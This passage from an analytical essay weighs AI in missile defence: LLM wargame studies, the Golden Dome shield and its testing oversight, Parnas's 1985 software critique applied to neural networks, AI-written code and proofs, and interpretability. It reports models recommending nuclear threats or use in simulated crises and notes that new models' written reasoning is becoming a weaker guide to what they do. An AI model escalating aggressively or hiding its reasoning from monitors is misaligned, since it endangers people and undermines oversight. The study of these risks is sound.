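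The sample is also small. Claude never started an all-out war in 14 games, but even if the games were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent. The setting may have encouraged aggression too. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, and every game produced a winner, which a real nuclear war might not. The results show that these models can escalate under such conditions, but not how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

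#### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test with far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They put each of the resulting 9,514 questions to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack.

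Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of these answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

These figures look much lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length. That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent he found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and his setting, in which each model faced an opponent and could win or lose.

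For anyone considering a model as an adviser, the most worrying result is how often the answers changed when the researchers changed only the order of the choices. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. An official who asked once would not know that asking again with the choices in a different order might have produced the opposite advice.

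Consistency would not be enough either, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The test has clear limits. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, who might also have disagreed with one another or changed their minds. The questions had no correct answers, and a model could not ask for more information or suggest private talks, as a real adviser could. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts.

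## Does Golden Dome repeat the Star Wars software problem?

Golden Dome is the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered on 27 January 2025. Stone reports in *U.S. Successfully Tests Radar That Could Link To Trump's Golden Dome* that Trump called it a continuation of Reagan's SDI. His order asked for a design that could stop every kind of missile attack, whether from a small "rogue" state or from a power such as Russia or China. Golden Dome would give AI a more direct part in a battle than most proposed uses in nuclear command would.

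In September 2026, Michael Guetlein, the Space Force general in charge, first explained how the Pentagon would do this. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said the programme would connect existing weapons and sensors by 2028 to defend against a rogue state or a "decapitation" attack (a surprise strike on the country's leaders), then add new technologies such as directed-energy weapons by 2035. The Pentagon puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything in Trump's order. Guetlein says outsiders have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon has kept most of it secret and refused to brief the budget office.

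### The "glue layer"

Two days into the job, in July 2025, Guetlein said that his first task was to create a command-and-control network, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. The armed forces already had the missile defense systems Patriot, THAAD, Aegis and GMD, but had developed them separately. General Gregory Guillot, who heads US Northern Command, told Congress that someone had to tie together "probably a dozen or more" command systems so that operators could follow an attack on one screen from launch to the final seconds. Guetlein calls the software that would do this the "glue layer".

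Nine companies are building the software. Six formed a group in 2025, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The members include Anduril and Palantir, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*. Each company has its own contract, but they decide together who will build what, and they brief Guetlein every week. They can vote out a company that falls behind, although his chief engineer has the final say. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* quotes Guetlein as saying this peer pressure is working "phenomenal". It gives the companies a good reason to expose one another's delays, but less reason to question an assumption about the enemy that all nine share.

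The plan was to demonstrate the command software in the summer of 2026, connect interceptors to it by the summer of 2027 and have a first working defence a year later. A lack of money may delay this. Nearly all of Golden Dome's funding comes from a special budget bill passed in 2025, and Guetlein warned in August 2026 that the work would stop without more money. The next month, the Senate's Republican majority leader indicated that a second bill was unlikely.

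### What the tests exercised

In March 2026 Guetlein reported that the companies had demonstrated their software live, and that it was "comparable" to what the Missile Defense Agency and the Army already had. That was quick work for a group less than a year old. But the glue layer is supposed to run a single defence of the whole country, which the older systems can't do, so matching them doesn't show that it can. Guetlein gave no details of the demonstration.

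In August he described two larger tests, which Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) reports most fully. He said only that the earlier one, in autumn 2025, scored "a bullseye hit" in the intended conditions and showed that his approach to command and control was right.

More is public about the June 2026 test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, which used drones and cruise missiles as targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat "flawlessly and autonomously" found, targeted and destroyed them all. Guetlein said the test put more threats in the air than any before it at White Sands and met every objective he had set. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that both tests were meant to validate the software and try new links between sensors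 and weapons.

These tests improve on GMD's record in two ways. The White Sands defence faced many targets at once, and the Missile Defense Agency planned and ran the test from scratch in under six months. If the agency can keep up that pace, engineers will find and correct mistakes far sooner than they could with GMD. Gibson said the programme wanted "to learn where failure is so we can build to success". Parnas could have agreed that software becomes reliable this way.

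But cruise missiles and drones stay in the atmosphere and fly much more slowly than a warhead from an intercontinental missile. Success against them is weak evidence that the software can pick out a warhead in midcourse, and nobody has yet put a new space-based interceptor into orbit for it to control. Guetlein told Aerospace America (*Guetlein*, 2026) that the tests showed the command system, sensors and weapons would be effective against the threats "as they are currently designed". He added that the June test was only "a fraction" of what the programme has to do by 2028.

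Two successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of 78 percent, by the zero-failure calculation. Guetlein has promised Trump one major test a year until the summer of 2028. If the tests in 2027 and 2028 also succeed, the limit falls only to about 53 percent. Even that assumes all four tests tried the same system, but programmers will keep adding to the software. The tests are sensible steps in development, and officials have not presented them as proof of reliability. Still, even four successes would be weak evidence for relying on the shield in 2028.

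### Who checks the results

Outsiders know about many of the weaknesses in earlier missile-defence tests because the Pentagon has an independent test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983. It approves the test plans for the largest programmes and reports on the results, but it can't stop a programme.

In late April 2025 the test office put Golden Dome on the list of programmes it would oversee. Within days it heard from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was seeking work on the shield. On 27 May Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Officials described this sequence to Bertrand in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. The office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May, 30 in June and 45 the following January, according to tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The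 part that covers space and strategic weapons went from 14 posts to 3, then back up to 9.

In Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025), several unnamed sources said that the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome was the final provocation after years of friction with the armed services. Officials feared that the testers would delay the shield and make it more expensive, so they took the matter to the White House. One source said the office was told that the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump".

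Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and was about removing duplicated work. Hegseth said in his order that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Defense Daily reported that when a senator asked Hegseth about the decision, he said the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome" and complained of years of delay.

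Hegseth's answer is weaker than his spokesman's, since a concern can include Golden Dome without being specific to it. The timing and the sources make a link plausible, but the friction predated Golden Dome and could have led to cuts anyway. The Pentagon could have helped its case by publishing the review. In August 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) that the Pentagon had still given them no analysis to justify the decision.

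The effects of the cuts are clearer than the motive. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. They lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173. The programmes removed included new missile-warning satellites and upgraded early-warning radars that Golden Dome might use, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website.

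DOT&E still exists. It issued its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, when Carroll Quade was performing the duties of director. In August 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that the office would work with others to settle "the appropriate level of oversight" for Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). That leaves open how much oversight the program will get. The Missile Defense Agency manages the whole system's integration, and it ran the June test to objectives that Guetlein set. He then announced that the test had met them. The Eastport panel's case for independent simulators and red teams applies here too.

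Hegseth said the change would let the services "go faster". He is partly right, because a defence that enters service early can be improved through use and repair. But that helps only against weapons that an enemy fires from time to time. A defence official told Bertrand that finding problems early is cheaper and faster anyway.

### A dial for automation

Guetlein wants AI to do much of what was on Parnas's list in 1985. It would combine data from military, commercial and allied sensors, interpret it, choose the best weapon for each target, direct the shot and judge whether it worked. "That all requires a bunch of artificial intelligence," he said in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He did not say which of these jobs would go to machine-learned components and which to ordinary programs.

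Operators would be able to choose how much the machines do, "from none to fully automated". In September 2026 Guetlein said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with a person approving every action. As a threat speeds up, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks the timelines make fully autonomous battle management necessary (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

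The 1988 congressional study expected much the same of the SDI. But a false alarm in the SDI would mainly have wasted ammunition. Golden Dome is also meant to stop cruise missiles and drones over the United States, where thousands of airliners fly every day, so a false alarm could lead it to shoot one down. After the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, keeping people in charge in peacetime is a sensible precaution, but it leaves open what happens when someone gives the software more control in a crisis that may not be a war.

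Bharath Gopalaswamy and Daniel Dant, who call Golden Dome "the right program", raise this problem in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026). They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take on its own, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes the operators change the setting.

The dial also complicates testing. The system behaves differently when people approve each shot, because they catch some errors and cause others. Crews would get most of their daily experience with the dial near the manual end, but a large attack would need it at the automatic end. The White Sands test provides some evidence about automatic operation, since by Hegseth's account the defence ran autonomously. It is unknown whether it would do as well against ballistic missiles.

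### Six points of comparison

| | SDI | Golden Dome |
|---|---|---|
| Size of attack | Up to 3,000 missiles with 30,000 warheads | For 2028, a rogue state or a strike on leaders; in the original order, any attacker |
| Space-based interceptors | Proposed | Prototypes, with flight tests due from 2027 |
| Enemy decoys | Largely unknown | Still largely unknown |
| Time for people to act | A few minutes at most | No more than before, and sometimes less |
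| Computing power | A constraint on the design | Plentiful |
| Experience with fielded systems | Terminal defences only | Patriot, THAAD and Aegis in combat; GMD in tests |

The smaller size of the attack makes the biggest difference to Parnas's argument. Nobody could have staged a full Soviet attack as a test, but the Pentagon could launch ten targets at once to imitate a North Korean one, though it would be very expensive. Engineers could also work out the heaviest load the computers would face. So the claim that realistic testing is impossible doesn't hold for the rogue-state part of the 2028 goal, at least as far as the number of missiles is concerned.

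A decapitation strike is harder to stop, even though it might involve only a few missiles. They could come from submarines near the coast and arrive within minutes, and a single warhead that got through could kill the leaders the shield was meant to protect. If the programme later tries to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, as Trump's order asked, it will face the Star Wars software problem at nearly its original scale.

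Space-based interceptors are meant to destroy a missile before it releases its decoys. In August 2026, twelve companies passed the first of four milestones by testing parts on the ground. The last milestone is to show that an interceptor works as part of Golden Dome. Guetlein considers the weapons physically sound and says he will buy them only if they prove affordable. Michael Griffin, who ran Pentagon research in Trump's first term, put the chance that boost-phase defence from space is technically possible at under one percent. If Griffin is right, or if the interceptors are too expensive, the shield will have to find warheads among decoys. Guetlein told the Senate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* that America's adversaries are adding decoys and other countermeasures to their missiles (Guetlein, 2026).

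Golden Dome would have the same amount of time to respond as Star Wars, because missiles have not slowed down. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, in a large attack the system would have seconds to assign interceptors to missiles and decide which missiles to leave for a later layer. A person could not approve each shot in that time.

Computers are far faster than they were in 1985, when the Cray-2, a leading supercomputer, could do just under two billion calculations a second. One modern graphics chip can do tens of trillions. This weakens Parnas's point about deadlines, since a machine with spare capacity is less likely to fall behind. It also makes it easier to simulate thousands of battles. But Parnas's case did not depend on computers being slow. More speed does not reveal what an enemy's decoys look like or correct a mistaken assumption in a simulation.

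### Why officials are confident

The strongest reason for confidence is that much of the equipment already works. Guetlein told the Senate that the technology for Golden Dome "exists today", and that the programme would begin with battle-proven systems. Guillot, who would use the system, expects to have something to show "much faster than a lot of people think". While the SDI's defenders in 1985 could point only to telephone networks and the space shuttle, Golden Dome's can point to interceptors that have destroyed ballistic missiles in a war, and to C2BMC, which already links several of those systems.

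Parnas might answer that he worried less about the parts than about combining them. Guetlein also sees that as the difficulty, and said in July 2025 that the services' interceptor networks had "probably never been brought together before". C2BMC's record in the Middle East is good evidence that such links can work, at least for the shield's regional systems.

Officials are also aiming for less than a perfect shield. According to Guetlein's statement, each new sensor or interceptor "increases doubt in the minds of those who may seek to attack". Most of the SDI's defenders adopted the same lower goal, and it has the same strengths now. A rogue state with ten missiles might well hesitate if it thought five would fail. But Guetlein also calls Golden Dome "the shield that will protect American lives" if deterrence fails, and that promise requires the kind of confidence Parnas was asking about.

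### An add-on or a loose design?

Golden Dome has features of both the add-on software that the Eastport panel warned against and the loose coordination it recommended.

A glue layer appears to be just the kind of add-on the panel had in mind. Patriot, THAAD and Aegis came first, and programmers now have to write the software to connect them. Gopalaswamy and Dant complain that the contracts so far have bought interceptors, satellites and launches, but not the rules for deciding which weapon should fire at which target. They seem to overlook the nine companies, though outsiders can't tell whether those companies are writing such rules.

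In other ways the programme has followed the panel's advice. Guetlein made command and control his first priority, ahead of the new interceptors, whereas the SDI's contractors had left it until last. He told the Senate that in his design "all components can operate independently". Gibson likewise says the architecture is based on "disaggregation". A Patriot battery can already fight without the network, so engineers can learn something by testing it alone.

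But Guetlein told the Senate that he wanted independent components for a different reason, because they can be replaced without rebuilding everything else, which saves money and time. A component that is easy to replace can still depend on the network in battle. Four months later he said that there should be "no seams" between the systems, and that "it all needs to be one system". He may mean that operators should see one picture, in which case the batteries can still fight alone if they lose it. But if he means that one program should choose the best weapon for every target across the country, he is describing the tight coordination that the panel thought would be hardest to test.

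Cost will push the programme towards the second meaning. Guetlein worries about firing multi-million-dollar interceptors at cheap missiles, and software that assigns each weapon perfectly wastes fewer of them. The panel had warned the SDI office about this temptation. Space-based interceptors would add to the pressure, since they would have no crew and might rely on other satellites for aiming data. A fault in the glue layer could then disable working weapons, however many companies had built them.

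The 2028 version, made mostly of existing batteries, could therefore come fairly close to the loose design, while the version planned for 2035 looks more like the system Parnas criticised. Officials could test which design the system is moving towards by switching off the glue layer during an exercise and counting how many targets the batteries still hit.

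## Which of the 1985 arguments hold for machine-learned components?

Parnas was writing about rules set by programmers, so his arguments may not apply to a component that learns from data, or may apply for different reasons. The limits he saw on the size of programs and proofs have largely disappeared. His points about unknown enemies and missing specifications are at least as strong now as in 1985.

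### Unknown targets

Machine learning solves one of the problems Parnas raised, that programmers had no expert to ask how to tell warheads from decoys. A learned component needs only labelled recordings, which are plentiful for some tasks. Test firings and space launches provide examples of single rockets, and American sensors presumably recorded hundreds of ballistic missiles during Iran's attacks on Israel.

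A learned component can depend more heavily on familiar targets than a written program does. A programmer who has never seen a particular missile can still write in the laws of motion, which every missile obeys. A component might learn something equivalent in training, or it might learn any other pattern that happened to go with the label. Suppose most of the recordings labelled "launch" come from a few test ranges in clear weather. Location and weather would then separate launches from other flashes almost as well as the rocket's exhaust does, and nothing in the training would make the component rely on the exhaust instead. The component would score very well on new recordings from the same ranges, but it might miss a missile rising through cloud from a forest road. Herbert Lin notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that machine learning is a form of statistics, so it finds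 correlations without establishing causes.

Statisticians can put a limit on the damage from distribution shift. Let e(train) be a component's error rate on fresh recordings from the same source as its training data, and e(war) its error rate in a war. Then

e(war) ≤ e(train) + d,

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of recordings. If the sources are identical, d is 0. If d is 0.3, a component that errs once in 1,000 recordings in training conditions could err on up to 30.1 percent of them in a war. If the two sources have nothing in common, d is 1 and the component could be wrong every time.

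This is a worst case, and components often do much better on unfamiliar data. But more recordings of the old kind reduce only e(train). Engineers would need recordings from the nuclear war itself to estimate d, and nobody has any.

Engineers can fill the gap with simulated data, but these depend on what the simulator's designers believe about the enemy. Suppose they assume that light decoys cool by at least 5 °C a minute in space and heavy warheads by at most 1 °C. A component trained on this simulation learns to tell them apart by their cooling rate. It might then classify a million more simulated objects without a mistake, which by the rule of three would put its error rate on such objects below about 3 in a million. But if the enemy fits each decoy with a small heater to slow its cooling, the component will classify every decoy as a warhead. The test would not have revealed this weakness,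 because the simulated test objects rested on the same assumption as the training data.

A common remedy is to vary the simulation widely. If simulated decoys cool at every rate from 0 to 10 °C a minute, the component learns to rely on something other than cooling, such as how an object wobbles. This protects the defence against heaters, but only because an engineer thought of heaters, or at least of decoys that cool slowly. John McCarthy's adaptable programs had the same limitation.

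Parnas's argument therefore holds in full for a nuclear attack and for decoys nobody has seen. It is much weaker for detecting a single launch, because real recordings of launches exist and new ones arrive all the time.

### Small changes with large effects

Parnas thought software was unreliable partly because programs lack continuity. Besides digital and analog systems, he described hybrids, which mix the two. His example was an electrical circuit containing a few diodes, parts that let current through in only one direction. Each diode has a small number of operating states, and within each state the circuit behaves continuously. Parnas wrote that engineers can analyse such a circuit state by state because there are usually few states.

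A neural network, the most common kind of learned component, resembles a circuit with an enormous number of diodes. It has many small units arranged in layers. In a typical design, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs that total. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of "on" and "off", far too many to check one by one. But when a unit switches, only the rate at which the network's output changes is different, and the output itself does not jump. The output is therefore a continuous function of the input, which is the property Parnas found lacking in programs.

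Networks also repeat the same simple operation throughout, and Parnas thought this kind of repetition made computer hardware reliable. It helps less in networks, because their behaviour depends on weights that differ from unit to unit. Testers can easily confirm that every unit multiplies and adds correctly, but this doesn't tell them how the network will behave.

Continuity reassures an engineer only if the function is not too steep. Mathematicians express this as

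|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|.

Here x and y are two inputs, |x − y| is the size of the difference between them, and f gives the output. L, called the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If a bridge sags by at most 1 mm for each added tonne, then L is 1 mm per tonne. An engineer who has tested the bridge with ten tonnes therefore knows that five more will add at most 5 mm of sag. This prediction relies on a small L as well as on continuity.

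Suppose a network raises an alarm when its score passes 0.5, and it gives a harmless recording a score of 0.1. The score has to rise by 0.4 to cause a false alarm, so the recording has to change by at least 0.4/L. If L is 1, that is a change of 0.4, which would be easy to see on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1,000, a change of 0.0004 might be enough.

Networks can easily be this steep because each layer can enlarge the differences it receives. If each of ten layers can triple a difference, the network could multiply it by up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The true value of L may be much lower, since the changes one layer enlarges most may not be the ones the next layer enlarges most. But the true value is hard to find, and an engineer who knows only the upper limit can guarantee almost nothing.

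#### Why random tests can miss the problem

Even a single layer can be sensitive to small changes if its input is large. Suppose a detector takes an image of 10,000 pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights could brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darken the rest by the same amount. Each change adds 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 raise it by 1, enough to turn a clear "no" into a clear "yes".

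Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, a hundredth as much, because most of the changes cancel out. Testers could add noise to thousands of images, never see the detector change its answer, and conclude that it was stable.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that real image classifiers had this weakness. Changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Language models can also be sensitive to irrelevant details, such as the order of the options in Jensen and colleagues' simulated crises.

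An enemy chooses the shape, paint, temperature and spin of his decoys, which gives him some control over what an American satellite's sensors receive, though he can't normally edit the pixels themselves. He would not know the American network's weights, so he would have to experiment on a network of his own and hope that the same trick worked on the American one. Researchers have found that such tricks often carry over between networks trained for the same task. But he couldn't check this before the war, so he would have to attack without knowing whether his decoys would work.

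Engineers can make a network less steep by limiting its weights or by training it on adversarial examples. This often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the network must stay steep enough to tell warheads from decoys. Suppose the sensor recordings of an empty balloon and of one with a warhead inside differ by only 0.01. A network that scores the warhead at 0.9 and the empty balloon at 0.1 needs an L of at least 80. The better the enemy's imitation, the steeper the network has to be to distinguish it from a warhead, and the more easily small changes can mislead it.

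Parnas's conclusion about testing holds for neural networks, but his reason applies only to conventional programs, which may treat fifteen tonnes as a separate case. A neural network's output may change so steeply between ten and fifteen tonnes that we can infer little about its output at twelve from tests at those two points.

### What can anyone prove about a network?

If testing a few inputs is not enough, engineers can try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region. A verification program calculates the highest and lowest value that each unit could receive for inputs in that region. Many units turn out to be always on or always off there, so the program can treat them as fixed. It may have to check both possibilities for each of the others, and each such unit doubles the number of cases. If the program can show that the property holds in every case, it has proved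 it for the whole region, including inputs nobody has tested.

Guy Katz and colleagues used such a method in 2017 on a set of small networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each had 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. They proved, for example, that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong turn to the right. Later programs can prove properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, though usually only for very small changes to an image.

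*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine additional sets of problems. The organisers ran the programs on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalise their settings before they saw the final problems. The contest used a standard format for specifications, so it measures how well a program can prove a property that somebody has already written down.

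People could write down useful properties for the collision networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. Nobody knows how to define a missile launch in terms of the brightness of 10,000 pixels. If engineers could do that, they could program the definition directly and would need a learned component much less. Labelled examples take the place of a specification, but they give the correct output only for the inputs they include.

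For images, researchers therefore usually prove a substitute property called local robustness. They take one recording and prove that no change smaller than some limit, even an adversarial one, will alter the network's answer. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer was right. A component that answers "no launch" to every recording is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes, but it would miss every attack. A proof about 1,000 recordings also doesn't cover a recording that differs from all of them by more than the limit, as one of a new type of missile probably would.

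Requiring robustness can be a mistake. If the warhead in its balloon and the empty balloon differ by less than the limit, a network that is robust around both has to give them the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong.

Engineers can still specify parts of a learned component's behaviour. They could require that a new radar track confirming an attack never lowers the estimated chance of one, or that the component never reports more missiles than the sensors are tracking. They could prove such properties for a small network, or enforce the second with a few lines of ordinary code to check the output. These rules would catch some absurd results but would not show whether the tracks were real missiles, so the argument from missing specifications remains one of the strongest against relying on learned components.

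### Repair by retraining

Parnas argued that software becomes reliable only through use and repair, and he knew that repairs can cause new errors. Retraining a machine-learned component on its mistakes can also cause new errors.

Training corrects an error by adjusting the parameters a little at a time. Let E be the error on a new recording. In the simplest method, one step changes the parameters θ to

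θ − η∇E,

where ∇E lists how quickly the error changes as each parameter changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The same step changes the component's score on an old recording by approximately

−η(∇f · ∇E),

where ∇f lists how quickly the old recording's score changes with each parameter. This is zero only if the parameters that matter for the new recording don't matter for the old one, or if their effects happen to cancel. Usually neither is true, so a correction for burning oil wells can shift the score for a missile. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

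The average error rate can hide such damage. Suppose a component gets 1,000 of 100,000 stored recordings wrong, and retraining reduces this to 600. Retraining may have corrected 400 mistakes and introduced none, or corrected 900 and introduced 500. In the second case the component is better on average, but operators who had learned when to distrust it would have to learn again.

A change to written code can also affect behavior elsewhere in the program, but programmers can limit this by dividing the program into modules. An engineer who changes the module for the Earth's shape can often argue that the code for radio links will behave as before. In an ordinary neural network, almost any parameter may affect any output, so engineers can't make that argument.

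As precautions, engineers can mix the old recordings into the new training data, compare the old and new versions case by case, and run both side by side for a while before switching. They can also leave the network alone and add a written rule, for example to ignore steady flames at the known positions of oil wells. If they add enough of these rules, they end up with the kind of rule-based program that Parnas distrusted most.

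One clear advantage of retraining is that nobody has to understand the mistake. In 1991 programmers had to find the fault in the Patriot's clock before they could correct it, whereas engineers could retrain a learned component on recordings of the previous night's attack. Learned components might therefore improve faster than hand-written ones in a long conventional war, but in a nuclear war the recordings would arrive too late to help.

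### Programs and proofs written by AI

Two of Parnas's arguments relied on limits of scale that now look doubtful. He thought no program generator would produce large, fast programs from a description of the desired result, and the programs he had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long.

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude translated it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days to convert 535,496 lines of code. At least two other copies checked each copy's code for mistakes. The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have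 needed a year. He released the new version on 20 August (Bun, 2026).

The program is about a nineteenth as long as the early estimate for the SDI, but more than a thousand times as long as the programs whose proofs Parnas had seen. The speed of the work also suggests that a length of ten million lines would no longer be an obstacle in itself.

Claude had two things that the SDI's programmers would have lacked: an old program that showed what the new one should do in every situation, and a set of tests that ran as many as 1.39 million checks each time. Sumner merged the new code only after it passed all the tests. Parnas would have called the old program a step-by-step specification, and he had never doubted that a computer could translate one. Bun's engineers had also built the same system before, so they had the experience with a similar system that Parnas thought necessary.

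The translation still introduced 19 known errors, which the programmers have since corrected. Two of them resemble mistakes in military systems:

- **A step that ran only during development.** Claude copied a check from the old code that also carried out a necessary step. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the step disappeared with it. The development version worked.
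- **A limit that was too low.** Claude left a temporary value in the code that reduced the number of file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects needed more.

In the first case the program differed between development and use, and in the second it failed only under a heavy load. A million checks missed both faults. Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one that the old tests had evidently missed too. Zig's founder, Kelley (2026), writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the quality of Bun's code had long worried his team, so the old version may be a low standard for comparison. Kelley has an interest in defending Zig, but his point is fair.

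#### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proof has advanced even further beyond what Parnas had seen. In 2009, a team proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

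Parnas distrusted long proofs that only their authors had read. Nobody will read a proof of 180 million lines, but a computer can now check it. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a small, verified program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof. It doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense along the way, because the program rejects it and the AI has to try again.

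The check covers only the proof. It can't show that the theorem is the one people needed, and here Parnas's argument is as strong as ever. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). The simplest starts from a false statement in school algebra:

if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. Researchers gave a statement with the wrong answer to an AI that translates mathematics into Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. The AI declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became a theorem that a computer would accept.

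Less obviously, a missile defence could fail even if a proof about its software is correct, because the enemy can violate the proof's assumptions. Suppose an AI proves that the software never confuses decoys with warheads as long as the decoys cool faster. The enemy would only need to put heaters in its decoys, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Such mistakes are common when an AI writes the specification. In one experiment, researchers asked leading models to describe real software in a formal language. The descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct grammar but only about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, it essentially gave a textbook description of the method Etcd is based on, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself.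 In another study, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the graduate-level mathematical statements an AI wrote, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial reason to stress that people must review specifications, but these results come from other researchers.

Even a doubtful specification can help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's programming tool, had Claude translate some of the company's software into Lean. With a couple of short instructions, he got 16 sets of corrections. Some fixed race conditions, which are mistakes that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Parnas had thought practical proof methods could hardly deal with programs that do several things at once.

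His arguments about scale have therefore lost most of their force for the parts of a defence that are written as code, such as those that pass messages, keep time and combine tracks. An AI with a good specification could plausibly have caught the faulty line-check messages of 1980 and the Patriot's clock error. AI helps much less with a learned component, because nobody has a specification of what it should recognise.

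### Reading the network instead of testing it

Engineers could manage with fewer tests if they could see how a network reaches its answers. They might find, for example, that a launch detector was relying on the locations of test ranges, and correct it before a war. People can at least read a conventional program module by module, but Lin writes that people who examine a large network's parameters generally can't turn them into understandable rules.

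Interpretability research tries to change this. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and in December Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published a year earlier, describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

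Less ambitious tools have made progress. Anthropic uses some of them to monitor its deployed models by translating part of a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Work on these tools is urgent partly because the written reasoning of new models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

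These findings come from some of the largest language models. A network that classifies infrared flashes could be thousands of times smaller and much easier to understand, so it might still be possible to inspect a launch detector despite the shift at Anthropic. But the shift does count against any plan to use a large language model for attack assessment and rely on inspection to make up for missing tests.

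Inspection also reveals only what is in the network. It might show that a component identifies decoys by how quickly they cool, but it cannot show whether the enemy has fitted its decoys with heaters.

### What early warning can measure in peacetime

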